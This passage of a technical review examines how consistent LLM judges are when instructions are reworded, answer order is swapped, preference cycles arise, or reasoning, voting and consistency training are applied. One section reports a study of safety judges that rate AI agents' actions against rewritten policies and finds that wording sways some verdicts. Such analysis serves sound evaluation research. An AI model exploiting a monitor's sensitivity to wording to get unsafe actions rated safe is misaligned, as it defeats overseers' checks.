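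The new version has no reversed questions. An automated check confirms that the two instructions in each pair allow the same answers, give them the same meaning and name the same quality. But no independent person or model checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and print all 20 instructions so that readers can decide.

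In one borderline pair of instructions from the preference task, the first asks which response to a question "is better" and the second asks which "is of higher quality". A judge that changed its verdict between them might be reading them well. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from dripping tonight. One response bluntly tells them to close the valve under the sink, and the other is a well-written guide to replacing the washer. A careful person could call the valve advice better, because it solves the problem tonight, and the guide higher in quality.

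The coherence instructions are much more alike. All five use the word "coherence" or "coherent" and define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent. A change of meaning is therefore unlikely to explain the coherence task's loss, which was the largest in the study. The preference instructions alternate between "better", "higher quality" and "stronger", so some of the smaller loss of 0.045 on that task may reflect real differences in the question.

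Even a request for a particular format can matter. Some relevance instructions asked the judge to answer "A or B only", while two left out any such restriction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of relevance prompts in one half of the test and 12% in the other, and Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute much of its apparent inconsistency to this difference. They counted unreadable answers as disagreements, although Sonnet may have preferred the same passage both times. (They excluded this result from the average because its repeat baseline was only 0.789.)

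### Safety rules that people checked for equivalence

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. A language model reworded the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: it restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front. The researchers had people check the rewordings.

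Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including how strict the rules were, who they covered and what to do when the evidence was unclear. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found no change on any point. They accepted 97% of the rewrites on the first attempt, and the model redid the rest until they passed.

Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt. All the judges ran at temperature 0.

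| Judge | Disagreement on an identical prompt | Additional changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Subtracting the verdict changes that would happen on a rerun anyway reverses some of the judges' rankings for sensitivity to wording. Before the subtraction, the rate of changed verdicts after rewording was about 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.3% for Haiku. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened on a rerun, and the 1.1 points that remain are too few to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of Haiku's changes came from the wording.

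Moving the exceptions changed more of Haiku's and DeepSeek's verdicts than any other rewrite did: an additional 6.4% and 9.1%, respectively. The annotators had unanimously agreed that this didn't change the policy's meaning, but Weng and colleagues accept that it may change which obligation stands out to a reader, so the agreement doesn't completely settle whether the two versions are equivalent.

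The judges did respond to real changes in the rules. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe. This change had several times the effect of even the most disruptive rewrite, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Most of these judges seem to follow the content of a policy, though its phrasing also sways some verdicts.

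GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large frontier model in the study, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than on a rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of the changes they observed were on clear-cut cases under an equivalent policy. This criticism seems unfair, because that percentage includes changes caused by the judge's own noise.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol may also be slightly too favourable because Weng and colleagues used the majority of three runs as the reference verdict for each case. A fresh run disagrees with a majority less often than with another single run. If they compared the rewrites with this majority, subtracting the disagreement between single runs removes a little too much and could hide a small effect of wording.

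The size of the effect also depends on the policy. With a second policy, the additional changes for the smaller judges ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 points, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of them to the most. A developer therefore can't rely on one published ranking to choose a judge for a different set of rules.

### Changing the answer, or adding meaningless text

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND describe a tool they built that rewords the answer being judged but not the instruction. The tool also changes an answer's layout or length and sends the judge exact duplicates. They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about ten items per test on most benchmarks.

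Their score is the share of verdicts that match an expected label, so it measures accuracy as well as consistency. A judge that gives an essay the same wrong mark every time would score zero. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges matched the expected mark for 60% of paraphrased essays but only 37.5% of exact duplicates. If the score measured consistency alone, the duplicates should have scored at least as high as the paraphrases.

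Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes, but on the essays the three layout changes scored 35%, 52.5% and 40%, no worse overall than the duplicates. With so few items, a single verdict can move a judge's score by ten points. The tool may be useful for finding particular mistakes, but these results are weak evidence of how much rewording changes a verdict.

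*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, avoids paraphrases on the grounds that a small change in the wording of a safety policy can legitimately change the verdict. One of its tests instead adds 64 random characters to the prompt, labeled as text to ignore. The meaningless string can't change the question. The study covered nine models, with ten runs on identical prompts and ten with a new string each time.

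Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge in both tests, changing its original verdict in 1.1% of identical reruns and 2.4% of runs with a random string. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 5.3% and 9.9%. The string raised the rate of changed verdicts by about 2 percentage points on average across the nine judges. When a third test swapped the order of two arguments, between 1.9% and 6.4% of verdicts changed. Averaged over all three tests, the rates ranged from 2% to 9%.

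These rates don't describe an ordinary workload. The study chose borderline items for most of its tasks, which should raise the rates. But on five-point scales it usually counted only moves of two points or more, which lowers them. The random-string test is still a useful complement to rewording because it suggests that some verdicts change when *anything* in the prompt changes. Part of the loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured may therefore be unrelated to how judges interpret particular words.

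Grok 4.1 with reasoning switched on was the least steady judge. It changed 11.7% of its verdicts on identical reruns and 11.8% with a random string, so the string seemed to make no difference, though high background noise may have hidden an effect, as with Haiku in the agent harness. Grok 4.1 without reasoning changed only 3.1% of its verdicts on identical reruns. This gap comes from a single pair of models, and the two may have run at different temperatures, because the study used temperature 0 only for models that accept the setting.

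## Order effects and circular preferences

A judge's verdicts can stay the same when it is rerun and still contradict each other. Researchers test for this by swapping the order of two answers and checking whether the same one wins. They also check whether the judge's verdicts on three answers, compared in pairs, fit a single ranking.

### Swapping two answers

Testing whether a verdict changes when the two answers swap places requires a repeat baseline, just as testing a rewording does, because some winners would change on a rerun anyway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used such a baseline on 439 questions. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a short explanation before each verdict and hardly changed their verdicts after a swap. Eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each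 option without writing anything, all did change verdicts. This is encouraging for judges that give reasons, but they were instructed to ignore the order, and each pair consisted of a preferred and a rejected answer from a training set, so many of the comparisons may have been easy.

Order matters most when the answers are close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, always in both orders. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. The model's bias also changed direction with the task. When its two verdicts conflicted, it had chosen whichever text came first 97% of the time on readability, but only 3% of the time on essays.

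The strength of the bias varies between judges too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave mismatched verdicts on 908 comparisons of summaries, picking whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 mismatches and leaned much less towards the second summary. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 comparisons to 27. Yagubyan reports the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, with the first answer winning most runs on 21 of 29 questions. The difference may come from the task, but Yagubyan's result may not be evidence of order bias, because the paper's use of "A" is ambiguous.

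A verdict that stays the same when the order of the two answers is swapped may still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where each pair has a known better answer. When the winner stayed the same after a swap, the judges' verdicts were correct on 60–69% of pairs, so 31–40% of these consistent verdicts were wrong. When the winner changed, their verdicts were correct on 47–51% of pairs. This is close to 50% mostly because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is correct.

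The way researchers read a verdict can also inflate measured order bias. To save money, some skip the written answer and take whichever label the model gives the higher probability as its first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this shortcut overstated order bias in every condition they tested. On 924 pairs where the judge did not open with a verdict, swapping the two responses changed the winner 89.7% of the time with the shortcut, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer in full. Only the lower figure applies to judges that reason before giving a verdict.

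### Noise alone produces cycles

A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. A set of verdicts violates transitivity when it contains a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even a judge with a sensible ranking will produce some cycles by chance, so a cycle does not by itself show a failure of logic.

Suppose the true ranking is A, then B, then C, and the judge gets each of the three pairs right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It can produce a cycle by getting A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$. It can produce the reverse cycle by getting A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, which has probability $(1-p)^2p$. The other six combinations all fit some ranking. The chance of a cycle is therefore

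$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict produces cycles in 25% of triples. That share falls to about 12% at $p = 0.864$, the average rate at which a single run matched the majority in Yagubyan's study.

The real rate should usually be lower, because A and C are further apart than their neighbours and so easier to tell apart. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, captures this. It gives each answer a strength $s$ and sets

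$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then about 11%, compared with 19% if A beat C only 75% of the time too.

Transitivity can also be applied to majority preferences. If A beats B in more than half of all runs, and B beats C in more than half, then A should beat C in more than half. Noise around a single ranking is consistent with this as long as the judge is right more often than wrong on every pair, so taking the majority over more runs removes those cycles. At $p = 0.864$, taking the majority of three runs on each pair reduces the cycle rate from 12% to 5%.

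### Cycles that survive averaging

More runs don't remove circular preferences that arise because the judge changes its criterion from run to run. Suppose a judge's rationales focus equally often on accuracy, clarity and brevity. It ranks three answers A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. Each ranking is transitive. But A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each of these verdicts occurs in two-thirds of the runs, so the majority preference is circular.

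If this judge runs once on each pair, it produces a cycle 33% of the time, more often than deciding each pair by coin toss would. Taking the majority verdict of three runs per pair raises the rate to 42%, and it approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. Cycles from noise become rarer with more runs, while cycles from conflicting criteria become more common, so a developer can tell the two causes apart by increasing the number of runs.

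The example is a version of the voting paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with rationales in place of voters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that language models behave this way. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

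Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition than majority transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Any single ranking with the same kind of independent noise on each item meets this condition. All seven models violated it on all four tasks, even with the wording and order held fixed. A violation can occur without a cycle, for example if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 70% of the time.

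A mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. Conflicting values can't fully explain this, because the mixture for one small model, OLMo 3 7B, contained the equivalent of nearly five rankings on a task about city populations, where only one order is correct. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, even though the stricter test had found violations there too. The models also weren't judging other models' answers, so the study makes it plausible that a judge mixes several rankings but doesn't show how common this is.

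### Circular preferences in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval ranks chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. This ranking makes sense only if the judge's preferences are transitive; otherwise, a different baseline could produce a different order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges' preferences are transitive, using 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, run at temperature 0.

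The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's four probabilities, treating an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts violated transitivity.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps in quality | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

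These figures include many violations of transitivity besides cycles. When ties are possible, 14 of the 27 possible sets of three verdicts violate transitivity, but only two of those are strict cycles. The other 12 involve ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Without the tie band, the rates for the three similar models fall to 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

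GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate of non-transitive preferences came mostly from ties caused by order bias. The order of the answers affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging two opposite verdicts gives a result near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that strict cycles were rare for this judge because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the remaining comparisons. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly transitive, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are good.

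For GPT-4-Turbo, violations were strongly associated with order effects. When it compared the three similar models, its preferences in all three pairs stayed the same after the answers were swapped on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions had a violation. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. Xu and colleagues conclude that order bias contributes to circular preferences but is not the only cause. For these three models, only one instruction supports a second cause. The association also doesn't prove that order bias caused the other 67 violations, since close answers make both order effects and violations more likely. Using both orders led to 17% to 44% fewer violations than picking one order at random.

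Xu and colleagues also told GPT-4-Turbo to write out its reasoning before choosing between the three similar models. Swapping the order of the answers then left its preferences unchanged in all three pairs on 301 instructions, up from 217, but transitivity violations rose from 68 to 153. The researchers suggest that written reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria. This explanation would fit the example of the three rationales, but the result comes from one judge and one set of models.

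### What a tournament repairs

Xu and colleagues found no strict cycle between whole models when they averaged over all the instructions and both orders. When they used a single run in a random order, they found one in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Even with full averaging, the ranking depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models held the same rank throughout. But when models are almost equally good, a tiny difference in win rate can swap their ranks, even if no preference is circular.

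As a remedy, they compared every model with every other model and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. The Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4% after a correction for answer length. They also designed a tournament that matches a new model against opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then requires comparing it with about 5 opponents instead of 19, and the ranking is almost as accurate.

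A tournament removes the dependence on a single baseline but not the circular verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model always puts all the answers on one scale. In the example of the three rationales, it would give A, B and C equal strengths, as if the judge had no preference between them, although the judge prefers one answer to the other by two to one in every pair.

### Low cycle rates and affected documents

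Cycles can make up a small share of triples and still appear in many articles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compared eight SummEval summaries for each of 30 news articles. They compared each pair three times on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, without giving reasons. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one.

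Gupta and Kumar say that the low averages mask widespread inconsistency, but much of the gap is simple counting. Eight summaries form 56 different triples. If each had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, the chance of at least one cycle would be

$$1 - 0.99^{56} \approx 43\%$$

The cycles were more concentrated than this calculation predicts. Mistral Small had a 4.1% cycle rate on coherence. If its cycles had been independent, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only 50% did. One reason is that triples share verdicts, so a single wrong verdict can create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best, that mistake creates six cycles, whereas reversing two neighbours in the ranking creates none.

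A few articles also seem to have been much harder to judge than the rest. On one of them, 17 of Mistral Small's 56 triples (30.4%) were cycles. Coin tosses would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20, so the judge had no usable ranking there. Gupta and Kumar say that this pattern "is not random noise", but noise would also cluster on articles whose summaries are close in quality. Knowing whether the same cycles returned on each of the three runs would help settle the question, but the published rates don't show this.

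Order bias may also have affected these rates. The study's 40,320 comparisons are just enough to run each pair three times, so it can't have run each pair three times in each order. If a judge always chooses the first summary and the order is random, 25% of its triples will be cycles. If the researchers instead list the summaries once and always show the earlier one first, the same judge will produce no cycles, because its verdicts will follow the list.

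Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles. For coherence, this improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, worsened it for another and made no difference for the other two. Removing a cycle makes the verdicts consistent but may reverse a correct one.

Cycle rates from different studies are hard to compare. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) gives rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. But these rates exclude triples in which one answer had already won both of its comparisons. Such triples can't form a cycle, so excluding them raises the rate.

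### Ties and the TrustJudge remedy

Developers often judge a pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. When Brocai and Becker did this, the rate of strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rounded to 0.0% in all 12 of their combinations of judge and task. A strict cycle would have needed three verdicts that each stayed the same when the order was swapped. But recording conflicts as ties largely replaced one kind of inconsistency with another. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had two ties and a winner, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

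Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also trace most transitivity violations to ties. They argue that declaring a tie when the judge gives opposite verdicts in the two orders discards information, because the judge may be much more confident in one verdict than in the other. Their main remedy adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total.

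Suppose that in one order the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning, B 20% and a tie 10%. In the other order it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The two verdicts conflict, so the usual method records a tie. *TrustJudge* adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives 110 for A, 70 for B and 20 for a tie, so it picks A.

The remedy reduced the share of five-answer sets with at least one violation of any kind from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. Some of this improvement is automatic, since fewer ties leave fewer chances for violations that involve ties. The share of correct verdicts also rose, by 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.9 for a much smaller Llama model. But a tie counted as wrong whenever one answer was better, so even breaking ties at random would have raised accuracy somewhat.

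Wang, Song and colleagues tested one reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It had violations in 64.0% of sets of five, compared with 37.0% for a Llama model of the same size. They suspect that training on maths damaged its ability to judge. The remedy lowered its rate to 18.5%, but when any judge reasons first, its probabilities for A and B follow one particular rationale. Adding them up doesn't account for the other rationales the judge might have written.

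### When a cycle is not an error

Some violations of transitivity are reasonable. A careful reader may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still see that A is better than C, because two small differences can add up to one large enough to notice. Brocai and Becker accept this for violations with two ties and a winner, which were most of the violations they found. Forcing the judge to pick a winner in every pair would hide its uncertainty without improving its judgment.

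Strict cycles can also come from a sensible rule. Suppose a judge always prefers the answer that is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity. With the three rankings in the earlier example, this judge will return the same cycle every time, even without noise or a change of criterion. The rule is fair in each comparison, but it doesn't identify a best answer because every answer loses to another. Rerunning the judge won't produce a ranking, so a developer who needs one has to decide how much each criterion counts.

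How much an inconsistency matters depends on how far apart the answers are. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, the small model Gemma 3 4B picked the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings agreed with human ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all 12 combinations of judge and task, agreement with the human ranking was closely related to consistency on the pairs furthest apart (a correlation of 0.90) and only weakly related to consistency on the closest pairs (0.25). There were only 12 combinations and the judges were small models, but the results are a good reason to worry more about cycles among answers of clearly different quality than among similar ones.

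Cycles may also help developers decide which judges to trust. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts from several judges and estimates each one's reliability without human labels. Higher reliability estimates correlated strongly with fewer cycles, and the method ranked texts better than a plain average of the judges did. It could still rate a judge as more reliable because of a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer.

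When a judge's changing criteria cause a cycle, each rationale may be sensible by itself. The judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. Someone who read only one of these rationales would have no reason to suspect a problem.

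## Whether reasoning, voting and training make verdicts steadier

The three main ways to make a judge's verdicts steadier are having it reason before it answers, taking a majority vote over several runs, and training it to be consistent. These methods may make verdicts agree more often by reducing noise or removing a bias, but sometimes they only hide the disagreement.

### Reasoning and order effects

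*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the comparisons resemble those a judge makes when it supplies rewards for training.

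SAGE measures order instability, the share of pairs on which the two orders give conflicting verdicts. It also counts ranking violations, the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. This count adds little to the first measure, because each pair with conflicting verdicts adds at least one violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of 13 judges in the hard version, had an order instability of 25.0% and averaged 4.08 violations per question. Order conflicts account for 3.75 of those, and for roughly 90% or more of every other judge's violations.

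According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 also fails in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the results list 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Human graders had an order instability of 33.2%, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure measures disagreement between people.

Sampling noise seems to explain little of the judges' instability. When Feng and colleagues ran 800 comparisons 20 times each, at least 97% of the runs matched the most common verdict. If the verdict in each order departs from the usual one 3% of the time, noise can make the two orders conflict on at most about 6% of pairs. Temperature hardly mattered either. The small model Qwen3-4B had an order instability of 37.9% at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

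The standard instruction is to explain before giving the verdict. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to give the verdict alone. The table shows the order instability for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 10.6% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
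| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without an explanation, 10 of the 13 judges were less stable in the easy version. In the hard version, seven were less stable and six were more stable. Feng and colleagues suggest that weak models need the explanation and strong ones don't. But three of the five judges that were least stable with an explanation, including GPT-4o-mini, became more stable without one, so ability doesn't explain the pattern well. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a hidden reasoning trace whatever the instruction says, so the test removed only its displayed explanation.

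Neither measure shows whether the verdicts are right, since a judge that declared every pair a tie would score perfectly on both. But the steadier judges tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, order instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on questions with known answers.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the largest, Qwen3-4B, reasoning raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 83.4% to 91.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from difficult material. Consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4% on reasoning problems, but on ordinary chat it was 95.3% with or without reasoning.

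This is probably because a judge that works out the solution to a problem will prefer the correct answer wherever it appears. Accuracy on the reasoning problems rose by almost as much, from 77.1% to 96.1%, so the judging itself seems to have improved. However, the study has no baseline from rerunning identical prompts, and the judge ran at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, so part of the gain could come from less random variation between runs.

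Reasoning also made the judge harder to mislead. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with its reasoning trace and 73.9% without it. But on hard chat questions, telling the judge who had supposedly written an answer (such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert") swayed it slightly more with the trace on. All the bias tests used this one small model.

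A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs, as in the earlier example of the three rationales. To test this, Feng and colleagues had a judge write a list of criteria once per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Order instability fell by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, though most of it remained. But the list comes from a single run, and another run might produce different criteria. All 15 verdicts could then change together and still be just as consistent with one another.

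### Certain after one rationale, different after the next

Reasoning can make a judge look more certain than it is. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the probability that a judge gave to each possible verdict, with and without first writing a brief explanation. They expressed the spread of these probabilities as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two answers in the RewardBench test set, the average spread was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. The spread also shrank for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.318 to 0.215.

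These figures don't show that the verdict would be steadier on a rerun. Wang, Zhang and Choi generated one explanation per item, always taking the most likely token, and then measured how uncertain the verdict was given that explanation. A different explanation might have led to the opposite verdict with equal certainty.

Suppose the judge chooses between A and B. Let $q_r$ be the chance of A after rationale $r$, and let $p$ be the average of $q_r$ over all the rationales the judge might write. Then

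$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[q_r(1-q_r)] + \mathrm{Var}(q_r)$$

The left-hand side is half the disagreement rate. On the right, $\mathbb{E}[q_r(1-q_r)]$ is the uncertainty that remains after a rationale has been written, and $\mathrm{Var}(q_r)$ is the variation in $q_r$ between rationales.

Suppose 60% of a judge's rationales lead to verdict A with 99% probability, and the other 40% lead to verdict B with 99% probability. The overall chance of A is 59.8%, so two fresh runs disagree 48% of the time. But two verdicts drawn from the same rationale disagree only 2% of the time. About 96% of the variation lies between rationales, where a single run can't reveal it. A judge that skipped the rationale might have given A a probability of 60%, and anyone reading that probability would have seen that the comparison was close.

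Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the narrowing to the judge committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. This can reduce accuracy. When the judges scored answers and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, the results were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When the judges picked a winner instead, explanations helped in seven of eight cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only short explanations, so the results may differ for modern reasoning models.

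Whether reasoning reduces noise depends on how much the rationales agree. Most competent rationales for a maths problem should reach the same answer, but a judge comparing two short stories may have several reasonable ways to argue for either.

### What a majority vote does

Voting deals directly with variation between rationales, because every run draws a new one. If each run gives a particular verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that this verdict wins a majority of $n$ runs, with $n$ odd, is

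$$M_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If a judge returns a verdict with probability $p = 0.7$ on each run, that verdict wins a five-run vote when it gets three, four or five votes. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so its chance of winning is 0.837. Two such votes disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs.

| Chance that one run gives the verdict | Chance that it wins 5 votes | Chance that it wins 15 votes |
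|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |

Voting helps least on the closest comparisons, which is why the most changeable questions in Yagubyan's study needed so many runs.

The formula also applies when the judge favors the wrong verdict. If a bias leads the judge to choose the worse answer 70% of the time, one run is right 30% of the time and a vote of 15 runs is right 5% of the time. Suppose the judge has this bias on half of a test set and is right 90% of the time on the other half. A five-run vote cuts the average disagreement rate from 30% to about 14% but also lowers accuracy from 60% to 58%, so someone who checked only consistency would wrongly conclude that the judge had improved.

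Voting also can't correct an error that the judge makes on every run. Jayarao and colleagues combined several runs of Qwen3-4B with its reasoning trace off, using three times the computation of one run. Accuracy rose by about 0.9 points on average over four kinds of task. Switching the trace on raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Little of the non-reasoning judge's error was therefore noise that voting could remove.

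Varying the votes may expose a bias that repeating them would hide. If a judge always picks the first answer, ten votes with the answers in the same order will be unanimous, but five votes in each order will produce a tie. Different models can also vote as a panel, though Feng and colleagues found only small gains from this. In the hard version of SAGE, a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B had an order instability of 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for its best member.

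Having copies of one model debate before voting was usually worse than not debating. In the hard version, debate helped only Qwen3-30B, lowering its instability to 51.8% from 64.9% when it judged without explanation. A single Qwen3-30B that explained its verdict had an instability of 41.3% and used less computation than the debate.

### Which rationale goes with the vote

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses voting. The model runs several times in parallel on each item. In each run, it writes its own principles for what a good answer should do, then critiques the answers against them. A vote across the runs sets the final reward. DeepSeek also trained a "meta" reward model that improves on plain voting. The company reports that running its 27-billion-parameter model more times gave better results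 than using larger models with up to 671 billion parameters.

The judge sets its criteria separately in each run, so this design samples different standards as well as different applications of one standard. The combined reward should therefore depend less on the principle chosen in any one run, but it also has no single rationale. If three runs favour an answer for its accuracy and two oppose it for its length, the vote count decides the result, and no text explains why accuracy should outweigh length.

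If a developer takes a vote over five runs but keeps only one rationale from the winning side, the stored text would not show whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. In the 3–2 case, it would also leave out the reasons of the two runs that disagreed. The verdict would be steadier than a single run's, but the rationale would still be one sample from the many that end in that verdict. Keeping every rationale along with the vote share would preserve the disagreement, but the developer would have to store several texts that may contradict each other.

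### Training a judge on its own agreement

Voting requires extra computation every time the judge is used. *ConsistRM*, Liang and colleagues' method, requires it only during training, where it uses the judge's agreement with itself as a reward. Suppose the judge compares answers A and B eight times, choosing A in five runs and B in three. One round of training then works as follows.

1. The software counts each A as −1 and each B as +1, and takes the average. Here it is −0.25, which favours A.
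2. It averages the labels that it assigned to this comparison in earlier rounds. If they were B three times and A once, the average is +0.5.
3. It adds the two averages. The total is +0.25, so the new label is B, even though most of the current runs chose A. A total of exactly zero would mean no label and no reward.
4. Each run that chose B earns +1, and each run that chose A earns −1.
5. A separate model converts every rationale into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the rationales by how similar they are to the others. A run that chose B earns a further 0.1 if its rationale ranks near the top.
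6. A training step makes the runs with higher rewards more probable.

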